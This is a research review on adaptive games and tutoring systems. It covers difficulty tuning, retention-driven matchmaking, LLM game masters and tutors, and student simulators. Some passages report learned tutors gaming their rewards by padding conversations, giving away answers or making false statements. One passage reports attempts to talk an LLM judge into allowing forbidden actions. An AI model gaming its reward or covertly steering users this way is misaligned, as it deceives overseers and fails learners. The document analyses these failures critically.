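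Such a manager has a clear influence incentive, since its reward falls when a player wanders away from the plot. By choosing which events happen, it also determines which choices the player gets to make. But the author sets the target before anyone plays, and the managers in this research train on thousands of simulated runs. Players' responses never change the target, so it can't drift towards whatever satisfies players most easily.

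### The *Nightingale* trial

Inflexion Games wanted a director that learned from its players. Yu and colleagues built one for *Nightingale*, an online role-playing game then in development, and tested it on real people. Players needed quests to progress and picked them up at a job board, which showed three at a time. They could close and reopen the board to see three new ones. There were 101 quests of four types: 33 to build something, 22 to craft an item, 27 to kill animals or monsters and 19 to acquire materials.

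The director was a bandit algorithm, and its reward was the number of quests a player accepted from each set of three. The 101 quests make 166,650 possible sets, far too many to try, so Yu and colleagues treated all quests of one type as equal. This left 20 combinations of types, such as two kill quests and a build quest. They also applied each result to similar combinations, so when a player accepted a kill quest, the estimated value rose for every combination that included one. After choosing a combination, the director drew quests of those types at random.

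The test ran for 52 hours over one weekend in 2021. The players were friends and relatives of the developers and didn't know about the comparison unless a developer told them. The studio assigned each player to the bandit or to random quests. Of 252 players, 44 switched between the two by mistake, which left 208 usable profiles.

| Measure | Bandit (75 players) | Random quests (133 players) |
|---|---|---|
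| Median playing time | 117 minutes | 171 minutes |
| Mean playing time | 211 minutes | 263 minutes |
| Acceptance rate, apparently pooled over all quests shown | 12% | 9% |
| Mean of the players' own acceptance rates | 28.5% | 27.5% |

The bandit produced no statistically significant gain on any measure. The difference in acceptance could easily be chance (*p* = 0.49). The difference in playing time favoured random quests and probably wasn't chance (*p* = 0.03). The researchers could match only 16 completed exit surveys to a version, and the answers were similar in both groups. The median player in each group agreed that finding a quest they wanted was frustrating.

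Yu and colleagues think the unfinished game may explain much of this. The director assumed that all four types of play were equally good, but killing and crafting were underdeveloped and the gathering quests were the easiest to complete. Many players may have had no preference for the bandit to find. People also played alongside the developers, so some may have kept playing for the companionship.

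The trial is a useful check on the simulations in the previous section, which gave programs simple users and thousands of steps. Here the program had a couple of hours with each person and four kinds of quest to choose from, and it predicted what people would accept barely better than chance. Grouping the quests made learning possible in that time, but it also hid any difference between a good kill quest and a dull one. A director that can't learn what a player likes is unlikely to change those preferences in a useful direction.

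The two main measures, quest acceptance and playing time, also gave different results. The bandit was trained on acceptance, but if Inflexion had chosen which version to release by playing time, it would have chosen random quests. One explanation Yu and colleagues offer is that random quests rewarded players only occasionally, and occasional rewards are known to be powerful motivators. If so, a director trained on playing time might learn to withhold the quests players want.

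### Difficulty as an optimisation problem

Electronic Arts (EA), a large game publisher, had far more data to work with. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) presents a system that EA used in several mobile games. Its main example is a puzzle game with more than 200 levels, in which players swap pieces to line up three of the same colour. Xue and colleagues looked for the difficulty at each point that would lead to the most rounds played over the whole game, whereas earlier methods made a game easier when a player seemed frustrated.

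They describe a player's position by the level *k* and the number of the current attempt *t*. From there, the player can win and move up, lose and try again, or leave. This gives a graph of positions joined by probabilities. If *R*(*k*, *t*) is the number of rounds we expect the player to play from that position on, then

*R*(*k*, *t*) = 1 + *w*(1 − *c*_W)*R*(*k* + 1, 1) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *c*_L)*R*(*k*, *t* + 1).

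Here *w* is the chance of winning the round, *c*_W the chance of leaving after a win and *c*_L the chance of leaving after a loss. EA estimated both chances of leaving from past players and counted seven days without play as leaving. The computer starts where no rounds remain and works backwards to find the best *w* for every position.

Because *w* enters the formula only as a multiplier, the best value of *w* is always at one end of the permitted range. The system should make a round as easy as possible if a win leads to more future rounds than a loss, and as hard as possible otherwise.

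In an invented example, a player who moves up has 100 rounds ahead on average, and one who stays to try again has 103. If 3% of players leave after a win and 4% after a first loss, the average is 97 future rounds after a win and about 99 after a loss, so the player should get the hardest board. If 10% leave after a tenth loss, the average after that loss is only about 93, and the player should get the easiest. It follows from the formula that the system helps players when they are likely to leave and can hold them back when they aren't. Xue and colleagues chose to count rounds partly so that the system wouldn't rush people to the end by making everything easy.

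EA adjusted the difficulty by choosing among 100 starting arrangements of the pieces for each level. At one level, players won 75% of rounds with the easiest arrangement and 15% with the hardest, so a player who always got the hardest would need about five times as many attempts to win as one who always got the easiest.

EA tested the system on live players, comparing it with randomly chosen arrangements. The optimised group started at 10% of players, grew to 40% after about a month and to 70% a month later. Across the three phases and two kinds of phone, optimised players played 4.4% to 7.9% more rounds and spent 4.4% to 9.0% more time in the game. In-game spending didn't differ significantly. Xue and colleagues think the players the system kept were the least likely to spend.

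This product adapts to people by setting the difficulty according to each player's level and attempt, and it learns from their responses because EA updated the estimates as new records came in. But the formula treats the chances of leaving as fixed and has no variable for a player's tastes, so the optimiser can't plan to change what players enjoy. It can still affect who stays, which is the other form of auto-induced distributional shift and is what the designers intended. After some months, most of the records EA uses to re-estimate the model come from players whose difficulty the model has been setting.

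*DL-DDA* (Ben Or, Kolomenkin and Shabat, 2021) proposes a similar method from another games publisher, Playtika. It uses deep learning and takes into account other players as well as the person playing.

### When easier games earn more

Another experiment did find an effect on spending. *Personalized Game Design for Improved User Retention and Monetization in Freemium Games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2023) analyses a mobile games company's trial on about 330,000 players of a similar puzzle game. The trial included people who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. Half of them kept the normal difficulty. The others got boards on which pieces of the same colour were 20% more likely to appear together, rising to 100% for those who had played fewer than five rounds.

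Players with easier boards bought less per round because they had less need for the extras that help with hard levels. But they played more, stayed longer and spent more in total, even on the first day.

The game's "gates" help to explain this. After level 40, and every 20 levels after that, players must wait five days or pay about a dollar to continue. Players who have progressed far that day are more likely to pay. Easier boards help players progress further, which makes them more eager to get past the next gate. Columbia Business School puts the calculated gains at 21% in advertising revenue and up to 79% in purchases.

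This is a measured change in people's later habits in a real product, and random assignment shows that the software caused it. The software used a simple rule and didn't learn, though a company that released the winning version would be learning from the outcome. The recorded data consisted of rounds, scores, coins and purchases, which don't show whether someone who came back for another month was glad of it.

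### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

In a game against other people, the opponent largely determines the difficulty. Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy a fair match. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, question this with data from a popular EA game. Here are the shares of players who stopped for at least seven days, by the results of their last three matches:

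| Last three results, most recent on the right | Stopped playing |
|---|---|
| Draw-loss-win, loss-loss-win, loss-draw-win or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw-loss-loss, loss-win-loss or loss-draw-loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win-win-loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

A win after two losses seems to keep people especially well, better than a third win in a row. Chen and colleagues propose to choose opponents accordingly. Their system looks at everyone waiting for a match and picks the set of pairs that minimises the sum, over all pairs, of

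*c*(*s*_i, *s*_j) + *c*(*s*_j, *s*_i),

where *c*(*s*_i, *s*_j) is the chance that player *i*, in state *s*_i, stops after facing player *j*. To estimate it, they first use both players' skill ratings to predict the result. A second model then predicts how likely each player is to stop, given that result and their own recent history.

To find the best pairs, the system treats each waiting player as a point and draws a line between every two points. Each line's weight is the combined risk if those two players face each other. The system then chooses lines so that every player is on exactly one and the total weight is as small as possible. This problem is called minimum-weight perfect matching, and fast algorithms for it have existed since the 1960s.

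Suppose a player who has just lost twice faces an opponent who has just won twice, ignoring draws. If the first player wins, their risk of stopping is about 2.7% and the opponent's is 4.9%, a sum of 7.6 points. If the first player loses, the risks are 5.1% and 3.7%, a sum of 8.8 points. The expected sum is 8.2 points if the match is even and 7.84 if the first player has an 80% chance of winning. The system will therefore favour pairing players on losing streaks with weaker opponents on winning streaks.

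If every possible match were even, a player's chance of winning, and so their risk of stopping, would be the same against any opponent. In this model, then, the optimiser can improve on even matches only by making some uneven, which gives one player a likely win and another a likely loss. It favours the player who is closer to leaving, because a win lowers that player's risk by 2.4 points and would lower the opponent's by only 1.2.

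Chen and colleagues tested the idea only in a simulation, built from 36.9 million real matches by 1.68 million players. For this test they predicted whether a player would stop playing for eight hours, rather than seven days. In each round they drew a pool of 100 to 500 players, paired them by one of four methods and counted how many kept playing. Their method kept 0.3% to 1.1% more players than pairing by skill in pools of 200 or more, but slightly fewer in pools of 100.

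Chen and colleagues also tried the pairing their model rated worst. In the largest pools, an average of 258.2 players kept playing, against 261.2 with the best pairing, so the choice of opponents could affect only about 1% of the players in a round. They argue that a 0.7% advantage per round would compound to 15% over 20 rounds. This assumes the advantage is the same every time. In a real game, a loss in one arranged match becomes part of the player's history in the next, whereas the simulation drew a fresh pool for each round. The simulation also used the same model to choose the pairs and to decide who stopped playing, so it couldn't have revealed a mistake in that model.

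Chen and colleagues note that the objective could instead be playing time or spending, and that the method could pair people for one-to-one tutoring. Xue and colleagues report that EA deployed the difficulty optimiser in several games, but Chen and colleagues report no deployment of the matchmaking system and leave tests under more realistic conditions to future work.

### Help that players can't see

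There is a good case for adapting a game to each player, because a single difficulty setting suits only some people and can shut out those who are new, slow or tired. In the game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, some levels took 20 or more attempts, and the share of players who gave up at a level correlated strongly with its difficulty (0.88). Someone on the thirtieth attempt may be grateful for an easier board. A menu with "easy", "normal" and "hard" helps less, because players have to judge their own skill in advance, and the right setting may change from one evening to the next.

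The usual objection is that the adjustments are secret. Xue and colleagues required their difficulty changes to be invisible, because players who noticed the help would feel less accomplished when they won. For the same reason, Mi and Gao (2025), in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, advise against changing a player's visible attributes and suggest slightly raising hidden ones instead, such as the chance of landing a blow. An EA patent application by Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2018), *Realtime Dynamic Modification and Optimization of Gameplay Parameters*, covers adjustments that "may not be detectable" by users, and Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2022) received a US patent under the same title.

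If a player's pride in a win depends on not knowing about the help, the design relies on a false belief. Many people would forgive that in a free puzzle game, as they forgive a parent who loses at cards on purpose. It is harder to forgive once money is involved. In the trial that Ascarza and colleagues describe, two people could pay the same price for help with the same level while the game gave one of them a much harder board. Because of the secrecy, players also couldn't tell if a company switched from maximizing rounds played to maximizing money spent. A further question is whether starting a game amounts to consenting to any of this.

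A studio could tell players that the game adapts, and perhaps let them switch that off, without announcing each easy board. Valve publicly described its director, down to how many seconds it lets a peak in intensity last.

### Language models as game masters

A language model can write a game's story, play its characters and decide what happens when a player tries something nobody planned for. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built a game master of this kind for a simplified form of *Dungeons & Dragons*, a tabletop game in which a human usually does all this. Players choose a theme and create characters. One model invents a plot and describes three rooms, the last with a final boss, while ordinary code draws the maps and places chests and enemies. On each turn, a player moves and types what their character does. A second model, the judge, checks that the action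 fits the rules and the story, and either passes it on or explains why it won't. A 20-sided die decides the outcome of fights.

A whole adventure is too long for the model to reread on every turn. The system gives it a plot summary, the last three phases of play, and notes attached to nearby map squares, so that a door someone broke an hour ago stays broken.

Nine experienced players tried it, and all of them thought it kept to the theme and found the enemies' decisions believable. But six said their choices had little or no effect, and eight met some strange behaviour. The judge rejected at least one action by each player, and most thought the rejections were fair. It also told a female character that a girl shouldn't explore a dungeon alone, though it let a male character do so. Berlaimont and colleagues used older and mostly small models, such as Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, so the results are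 weak evidence of what current models could do. They blame the weak effect of players' choices partly on the short memory and partly on a conflict between following the players and keeping the plot intact.

Players can also try to influence the game master. Berlaimont and colleagues tried 11 ways to persuade the judge to allow a forbidden action, including flattery, begging and false claims about the rules. The judge usually refused, but some models allowed the action much more often than others.

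*Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (Jørgensen, Tharmabalan et al., 2025) compared two AI game masters for people playing alone. The first used a fairly simple prompt. The second split the work between a narrator, which could call on separate tools for tasks such as combat, and an archivist, which recorded characters and places. Twelve people played both, and the second did significantly better on 9 of 14 ratings, including immersion, mastery and story coherence. It also scored better on autonomy and on how well the story adapted to the player, but those differences were too small to be significant in such a small group.

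In interviews, many players complained that the first version allowed too much. One felt guided by a game master in the second version, but said "in [v1] I am guiding the game master". Another liked that a character in the second version "doesn't just placate me". Adapting to a player's every wish can evidently make a game worse, at least for people who know what a good one is like. A few players preferred the first version for its long descriptions and because it required less of them.

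Neither team trained a model on players' responses. Berlaimont and colleagues did no training, and Jørgensen and colleagues improved their system by rewriting prompts and adding tools after hearing from eight people who had tested an early version. These game masters adapt a great deal within a session, but people did the learning between versions. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest training future versions on transcripts of role-playing sessions, which would teach a model how human game masters tell stories. They also plan to add software that recognises players' emotions and adjusts the story to them. *Left 4 Dead* estimated players' fear from the damage they took. Measuring emotions directly would also give developers a new number that they could train a game master to raise.

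## How tutoring systems model students and choose what comes next

A tutoring program estimates what a student knows from their answers, hint requests and response times, and uses that estimate to choose the next task. It can't observe the student's knowledge directly, just as a game director can't observe whether a player is frightened. If the estimate is too high, the program will seem to have taught the student more than it has.

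### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The best-known student model, Bayesian knowledge tracing, comes from Corbett and Anderson's *Knowledge tracing* (1994). It treats each skill separately and assumes that a student has either learned it or not. Four probabilities describe a skill:

- *L*₀, the chance that the student knows it before the first exercise;
- *T*, the chance that a student who doesn't know it learns it from one exercise;
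- *G*, the chance that a student who doesn't know it guesses correctly;
- *S*, the chance that a student who knows it slips and answers wrongly.

The chance of learning stays the same from one exercise to the next. *pyBKT* (2021), a paper on a software library for these models, points out that in the standard version students also never forget.

Let *L* be the program's current estimate that the student knows the skill. After a correct answer, it becomes

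*L′* = *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*],

and after a wrong answer,

*L′* = *LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)].

The top of each fraction is the chance that the student knows the skill and gives that answer. The bottom is the total chance of that answer, whether or not the student knows the skill. The student may also have learned something from the exercise, so the program finishes with

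new *L* = *L′* + (1 − *L′*)*T*.

Suppose *L*₀ is 0.40, *S* is 0.10, *G* is 0.20 and *T* is 0.15. A correct answer raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75, and the learning step takes it to about 0.79. A second correct answer takes it to about 0.95, a common threshold for mastery, and the program moves on to the next skill. (A wrong answer at that point would have brought it back down to about 0.76.)

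Now suppose the exercises are so easy that students who lack the skill get 60% of them right, but the program's guess rate is still set to 20%. It will again report 0.95 after two correct answers. With the true guess rate, the formulas give about 0.72. So about 28 of every 100 students who pass this way lack the skill, compared with the five implied by the program's estimate. With the right guess rate, the program would have required six correct answers in a row.

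Designers can reduce this error by giving each exercise its own guess and slip rates, one of several extensions that *pyBKT* lists. But they have to estimate those rates from data, and the estimates can be badly wrong. A correct answer raises *L* only if *G* and *S* add up to less than 1. If the fitted rates add up to more than 1, the model treats mistakes as signs of knowledge. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* shows that requiring sensible behaviour puts significant limits on the parameters, and the course notes *KT Learning Lab 1* list some proposed limits. Corbett and Anderson kept the guess rate below 0.3 and the slip rate below 0.1. Baker, Corbett and Aleven later allowed each to go up to 0.5. A model under either set of limits could not represent the easy exercises in the example, so it would still overestimate what students know.

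The model can also underestimate students. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Python course in Taipei where high-school students rarely wrote a correct program on the first try, often because of syntax errors. Under standard knowledge tracing, they would never have counted as mastering anything. Chung and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no skill with three numbers for each student: a starting level, a ceiling and a learning speed. As evidence, they used a language model to count the serious attempts at each problem, ignoring changes that only tidied the spacing, and to judge the quality of the student's conversations with a chatbot tutor.

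### Choosing the next task

The simplest policy is a mastery rule, which sets exercises on one skill until the estimate passes a threshold.

A bandit algorithm can learn which exercises work best from the results of earlier ones, but it doesn't model how each exercise changes the student. Reinforcement learning takes those changes into account and plans ahead. Because the program can't observe the student's true state, it keeps a probability for each state the student might be in and updates these after every answer. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, and adding a reward to Bayesian knowledge tracing turns it into one.

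The Taipei system keeps a collection of plausible combinations of its three numbers and updates their probabilities after each problem. To choose among four levels of difficulty, it simulates many possible sequences of problems and finds the one that leads to the highest performance. It gives the student only the first problem of that sequence, then repeats the calculation using the student's result.

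### What each reward encourages

A planner will pursue whatever its designers reward, and the usual candidates encourage different kinds of teaching:

| Reward | Teaching it encourages | How it can rise without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct | Tasks within reach, timely help | Easy tasks, hints that give away the answer |
| Estimated mastery | Practice until the estimate is high | Tasks that are easy to guess |
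| Gain between two tests | Whatever raises the later score | Drilling questions like those in the test |
| Time on task | Absorbing work, persistence | Slow or padded tasks |
| Student rating | Clear and pleasant lessons | Easy work, praise |

The mastery example shows how the second of these can fail. A student who gets the first two exercises right reaches 0.95, and the chance of that is 36% with ordinary exercises and 56% with the easy ones. A program that is rewarded whenever its own estimate passes the threshold will learn to set easy exercises, even if students' tastes never change.

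*Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a reward like this in a simulation. The simulated student is a neural network trained on records from ASSISTments, an online learning platform, and the program receives a reward of 1 when the student's proficiency at a problem first passes 0.85. The proficiency estimate can't be wrong in the simulation, because the network is the student, but it could be wrong for a real student in a classroom.

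Rewarding speed has a similar weakness. In 2000, Beck and colleagues trained a tutor to reduce the time students spent on each problem, and it did, but a tutor can do that by choosing quick problems that teach little.

Rewarding a tutoring program for results on a later test makes it harder for the program to succeed without teaching. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson built a program to teach German vocabulary, using a model in which students could learn a word temporarily and then forget it. The reward counted only words that students still knew on a delayed test. Compared with students who got words in random order, those taught by the program did 108% better and those who chose their own words did 53% better.

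The drawback of rewarding a scheduler for test-score gains is that each student supplies only one number, and it arrives late. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a scheduler for online courses that compared well with two other strategies on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout combined. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, the scheduler's reward was based on the difference between test scores before and after the course. *Towards Scalable Adaptive Learning with Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions an algorithm that needed about 1,000 learners to find a good policy for just 12 educational resources.

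Designers therefore often combine several rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) built a story in which children learned about volume with help from a friendly monster. The monster could give a hint, encourage the child, ask a guiding question or show a smiley face. It earned one point for each of eight test questions that a child answered incorrectly before the lesson and correctly afterward. It earned 0.1 for every reply the child marked as helpful, lost 0.013 for every hint and lost 8 if the child quit.

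Ten clicks on "helpful" counted as much as one more question learned, and the penalty for a child leaving was as large as the largest possible gain. There was no penalty if a child got a question right before the lesson and wrong afterwards. These weights are reasonable for a short lesson that children may leave early, but they also slightly reward the monster for being liked.

In the larger of two studies, scores rose by 0.85 questions in the version with the monster and by 0.43 in a plain version without the story or adaptive help, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). The children with the lowest initial scores benefited most, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the learned policy from that of the story.

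### When learned sequencing helps

A review of research up to December 2018 found about 40 experiments that tested learned teaching policies on real students. In 21 of them, a learned policy significantly beat every alternative on some outcome, usually a test score or the time to mastery. An alternative beat the learned policy in only one experiment.

The results depended on what students were learning. For word pairs and other independent facts, learned policies won in 11 of 14 experiments. Psychologists have good models of how people forget such facts, and the program can treat each one separately. For topics that build on one another, as in most school mathematics, learned policies did not clearly win in any experiment. Results were also weaker in classrooms, where only 3 of 15 experiments found a significant overall benefit and another 4 found one for weaker students. Of the 24 experiments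 that found some benefit, 17 used only weak comparisons, either random order or other learned policies that nobody had shown to work well.

Chung and colleagues ran a harder test in a five-month course at ten Taipei schools, with 770 students in the analysis. All students had the same lessons and chatbot tutor. Half received problems in a fixed order from easy to hard within each module, as is common practice, and the planner chose problems for the other half. On a written exam without devices, the planner group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The gain was 0.22 for beginners and practically zero for students who already knew some Python.

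Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the planner spent more time and made more attempts. This extra effort statistically accounts for almost all of the gain, but the researchers didn't assign effort at random, so they can't be sure it caused the gain. The planner targeted mastery, and the longer sessions were a by-product. A tutor rewarded for time on task would not be rewarded for making that time useful.

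Developers can also train a tutoring policy without writing a reward. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) trained a policy to imitate recorded decisions about how to work through each problem. Students made their own choices, and the program stepped in only when its policy chose differently. In a classroom trial, students with this policy did better on the final test, after adjustment for their initial scores, than students with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on far more data. The imitating policy also overruled students less than half as often.

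### Students who game the tutor

Students adapt to tutors too. Some discover that they can click through the options until one is marked correct, or keep asking for hints until the last one gives the answer. Baker and other researchers call this "gaming the system", which means using the software's feedback and help to get through the work without learning the material. It may seem sensible to a student who wants to finish quickly.

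A gamed answer gives the program false evidence of what the student knows. In the earlier example, the guess rate was 0.20. If students who don't know the skill also game a quarter of their exercises and always get those right, their overall success rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40. A model trained on everyone's answers will then estimate the guess rate as 0.40 for the whole class. Honest students will need four correct answers in a row to reach 0.95 instead of two, and students who game every exercise will also pass after four.

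Many programs count only the first attempt and treat a request for a hint as a mistake. That stops the simplest tricks, but it underrates careful students who check a hint. The effect on a learned policy can be worse. If the policy is rewarded when the student's next answer is correct, training will favour hints that contain the answer, because correct answers follow them in the log. Students then have less reason to try, and the next log contains even more gamed answers.

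Baker and colleagues responded by building software that detects when students are gaming the system and gives them extra exercises. They also proposed using the context of an answer to judge whether it was a guess or a slip. In Taipei, the chatbot was instructed to avoid giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort, and the website blocked copying and pasting. Students still tried to get answers from it. In one published conversation, a student asks for the solution, then for a hint, then writes "Please tell me the answer." Because the system rated the quality of such conversations, it could treat this student differently from one who asked what a line of code meant.

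### Language-model tutors and simulated students

A language model can respond to a student with any sentence, so it has many more ways to raise its reward than a program that picks exercises. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model tutors, describes a 2025 experiment in which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors on simulated conversations. Pushing the tutor to get problems solved immediately made it give away more solutions, while stricter teaching requirements meant students solved fewer problems in the short term.

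This kind of training takes more conversations than a developer could easily hold with real students, so most developers have another program simulate the student.

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a mathematics tutor this way. Their simulator divides each problem into pieces of knowledge, some of which depend on others, and records which pieces the simulated student has mastered. It also gives the student five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. At each turn, the simulator chooses what the student intends to do, such as attempt a step, ask for help or drift off the subject, then writes a reply to match.

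When the conversation ends, another model scores the tutor on eight qualities:

- accuracy;
- keeping the answer back;
- completing the lesson;
- managing how much the student has to handle at once;
- guiding by questions;
- getting the student to reflect on their own thinking;
- adapting to the student;
- emotional support.

An incomplete lesson earns nothing. None of the eight scores measures what a person has learned.

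At first, training lengthened the average conversation from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, while the average score from the project's own scoring model rose from 81.5 to 88.6. Nobody had asked for long conversations, but they evidently gave the tutor more chances to earn points. Chang and colleagues then reduced the reward for conversations that ran longer than the shortest completed one on the same problem. The average length fell from 15.0 rounds to 6.9, and the overall score rose slightly, to 92.9. Scores for guidance and adaptivity fell, so at least some of the extra rounds had raised those scores.

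Experienced teachers compared complete conversations without knowing which tutor had produced them. With ties counted as half, they preferred PEARL to the model it was built from 66% of the time, and to two specialised tutoring models about 80% of the time. They preferred the general-purpose models GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash to PEARL. The teachers judged how good the teaching looked, and the project tested no real learners, which is usual in this field. Of the 88 papers that Adak and colleagues examined, 10 measured human learning, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

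### Learning to satisfy the simulator

Suppose a language model is instructed to play a pupil who gets minus signs wrong. The model can already produce the right answer, so it drops the mistake as soon as the tutor sounds doubtful. A tutor that asks "Are you sure?" gets its full reward in one turn. Training therefore doesn't favor a careful explanation, even though a real pupil who believes that minus times minus is minus would answer yes.

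The simulated pupil was easy to satisfy from the start, so the tutor hasn't steered anyone into that state. But the training has the same flaw, because the reward rises without any person learning anything.

The risk that a teaching policy will fit the errors in its student model is older than language models. *Towards Scalable Adaptive Learning with Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning* warns of it, noting that no student model is completely accurate. In *RLTutor* (Kubotani, Fukuhara and Morishima, 2021), a flashcard program updates a model of the student after every session, practises on the model and then teaches the student. The experiment used a mathematical model in place of a real student. Most of the methods compared gave similar results, and Kubotani and colleagues list the gap between their model and real people as one possible reason.

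A tutor can be tested on simulators it wasn't trained with. PEARL scored 11 to 15 points higher than its starting model with each of three simulators, so its gains weren't specific to one. But simulators built from similar language models can share a weakness, such as giving in too easily. Chang and colleagues also asked experts to tell their simulator's replies from those of real students, and the experts were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good result for single replies, but it doesn't show that the simulated student would change as a real one does after ten minutes of teaching, which is what the tutor's reward depends on. For this reason, Adak and colleagues call surface plausibility the weakest form of validation.

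### Simulators trained on real students

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on the records of real chess players, English learners and mathematics students. One person's records are too few to train a model from scratch, so the researchers first trained a model on many people in each subject and then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals.

The simulator was tested on two abilities. In chess, "behavioural fidelity" is how often it chooses the real player's move, and "guidance responsiveness" is how often it switches from a wrong move to the correct one after reading a tutor's advice.

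| Simulated chess player | Matches the real player's move | Corrects a wrong move after advice |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4, told to play the student | 23% | 72% |
| Maia2, which predicts human moves but can't read advice | 45% | 27% |

Real data clearly improved the first ability. A tutor that practises on StudentSim is exposed to mistakes that real people make, whereas GPT-5.4 imitates a particular player's moves poorly, even when given that player's history.

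The second column measures how often the simulated student takes good advice. The real chess players never saw this advice, which a language model wrote afterwards using the correct move from a chess engine. A simulator therefore scores higher if it is easy to teach, whether or not the real player would have understood. Yang and colleagues chose this target deliberately, because a tutor can't learn anything from a simulated student who ignores advice. But a student who takes good advice 91% of the time may be far more compliant than most people.

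They then trained a chess tutor using the general version of the simulator, before it was adapted to individual players. The tutor was given a position and a real player's bad move, and it wrote advice. The simulator used the advice to choose a new move, and a better move gave the tutor a higher reward. They multiplied this reward by two other scores, one for following the intended teaching style and one for describing the board correctly.

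Eight competitive chess players rated the results without knowing which tutor had written what:

| Training | Advice without misleading errors | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 76% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 72% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim with the two extra scores | 91% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with GPT-5.4 made more factual errors than the one with no reinforcement learning. This is likely because its reward depended only on the student's next move, so false advice was not penalized if the student played well anyway.

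StudentSim's tutor did best on every measure, but it also had the two extra scores, which correspond closely to the two largest improvements. One score penalised false statements about the board, and the other rewarded the teaching style that the personalisation rating measured. The guidance rating, which neither score targeted directly, improved much less. Yang and colleagues argue that the simulator is responsible for the two largest improvements too, because both scores are computed from its internal representations, which a closed model like GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. But the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from having a more realistic student.

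To make the simulated reaction realistic as well, developers would need records of what real students did after receiving advice. The free science tutor that Schmucker and colleagues studied collects something close to this, because it logs whether a student's second attempt succeeds after a particular hint. Developers would need to guard against gaming of this measure, since a hint that gives away the answer also makes the second attempt succeed.

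## Whether engagement and satisfaction track learning

Developers get few test results from real students, but they get clicks, finished lessons and ratings every day, so training a tutor on those would be much easier. It would also be harmless if whatever makes students use and like a tutor more also makes them learn more.

### What the records contain

Learning analytics is the study of the records educational software keeps of its users. A learning management system, the website that holds a course's readings, quizzes and assignments, logs the pages each student opens, the days they are active and the work they hand in. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) examines such logs from several institutions, together with students' use of a built-in AI tutor. Apps for home study also count streaks, the days or weeks in a row in which a learner has done a set task.

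A log can show that a page stayed open for twenty minutes, but not whether anyone read it. It doesn't record what the student works out on paper, asks a friend or pastes into another chatbot. Someone has to set a test to find out what the student can do without the software a month later. Students who log in often may do better in exams, but keen students would probably log in more and score higher whatever the software did. To find out whether use causes learning, researchers have to vary how much students use the software and measure what they learn.

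### What students think they have learned

A student's rating depends partly on how much they think they have learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared that impression with test scores in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week, they randomly split each course into two groups for two classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture, while the other tried the same problems in small teams before the instructor gave the solutions. In the second class, on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both groups got the same handouts, slides and solutions.

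After each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test written by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials. Across 149 students, test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, enough to move an average student above about two-thirds of the lecture group. But the students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes than after the lectures. They also preferred lectures for all their physics classes.

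Deslauriers and colleagues think the students mistook smooth teaching for learning. Fifteen of the 17 students they interviewed found the active classes disjointed. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively, by which they mostly meant clearly and smoothly, also felt they had learned more. Once the researchers accounted for students' views of the instructor, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Students who watched the unclear lecturer expected to remember less than the other group but remembered just as much.

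If these had been two versions of a tutor in an A/B test, a company that chose by ratings would have released the one that taught less, even if no one had first lowered the students' expectations. Beginners may be especially easy to mislead, since the students who knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately.

*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar gap across whole courses, where 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial with the same kind of crossover, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. These students already had degrees and a year of medical school, and may have been better judges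 of their own learning.

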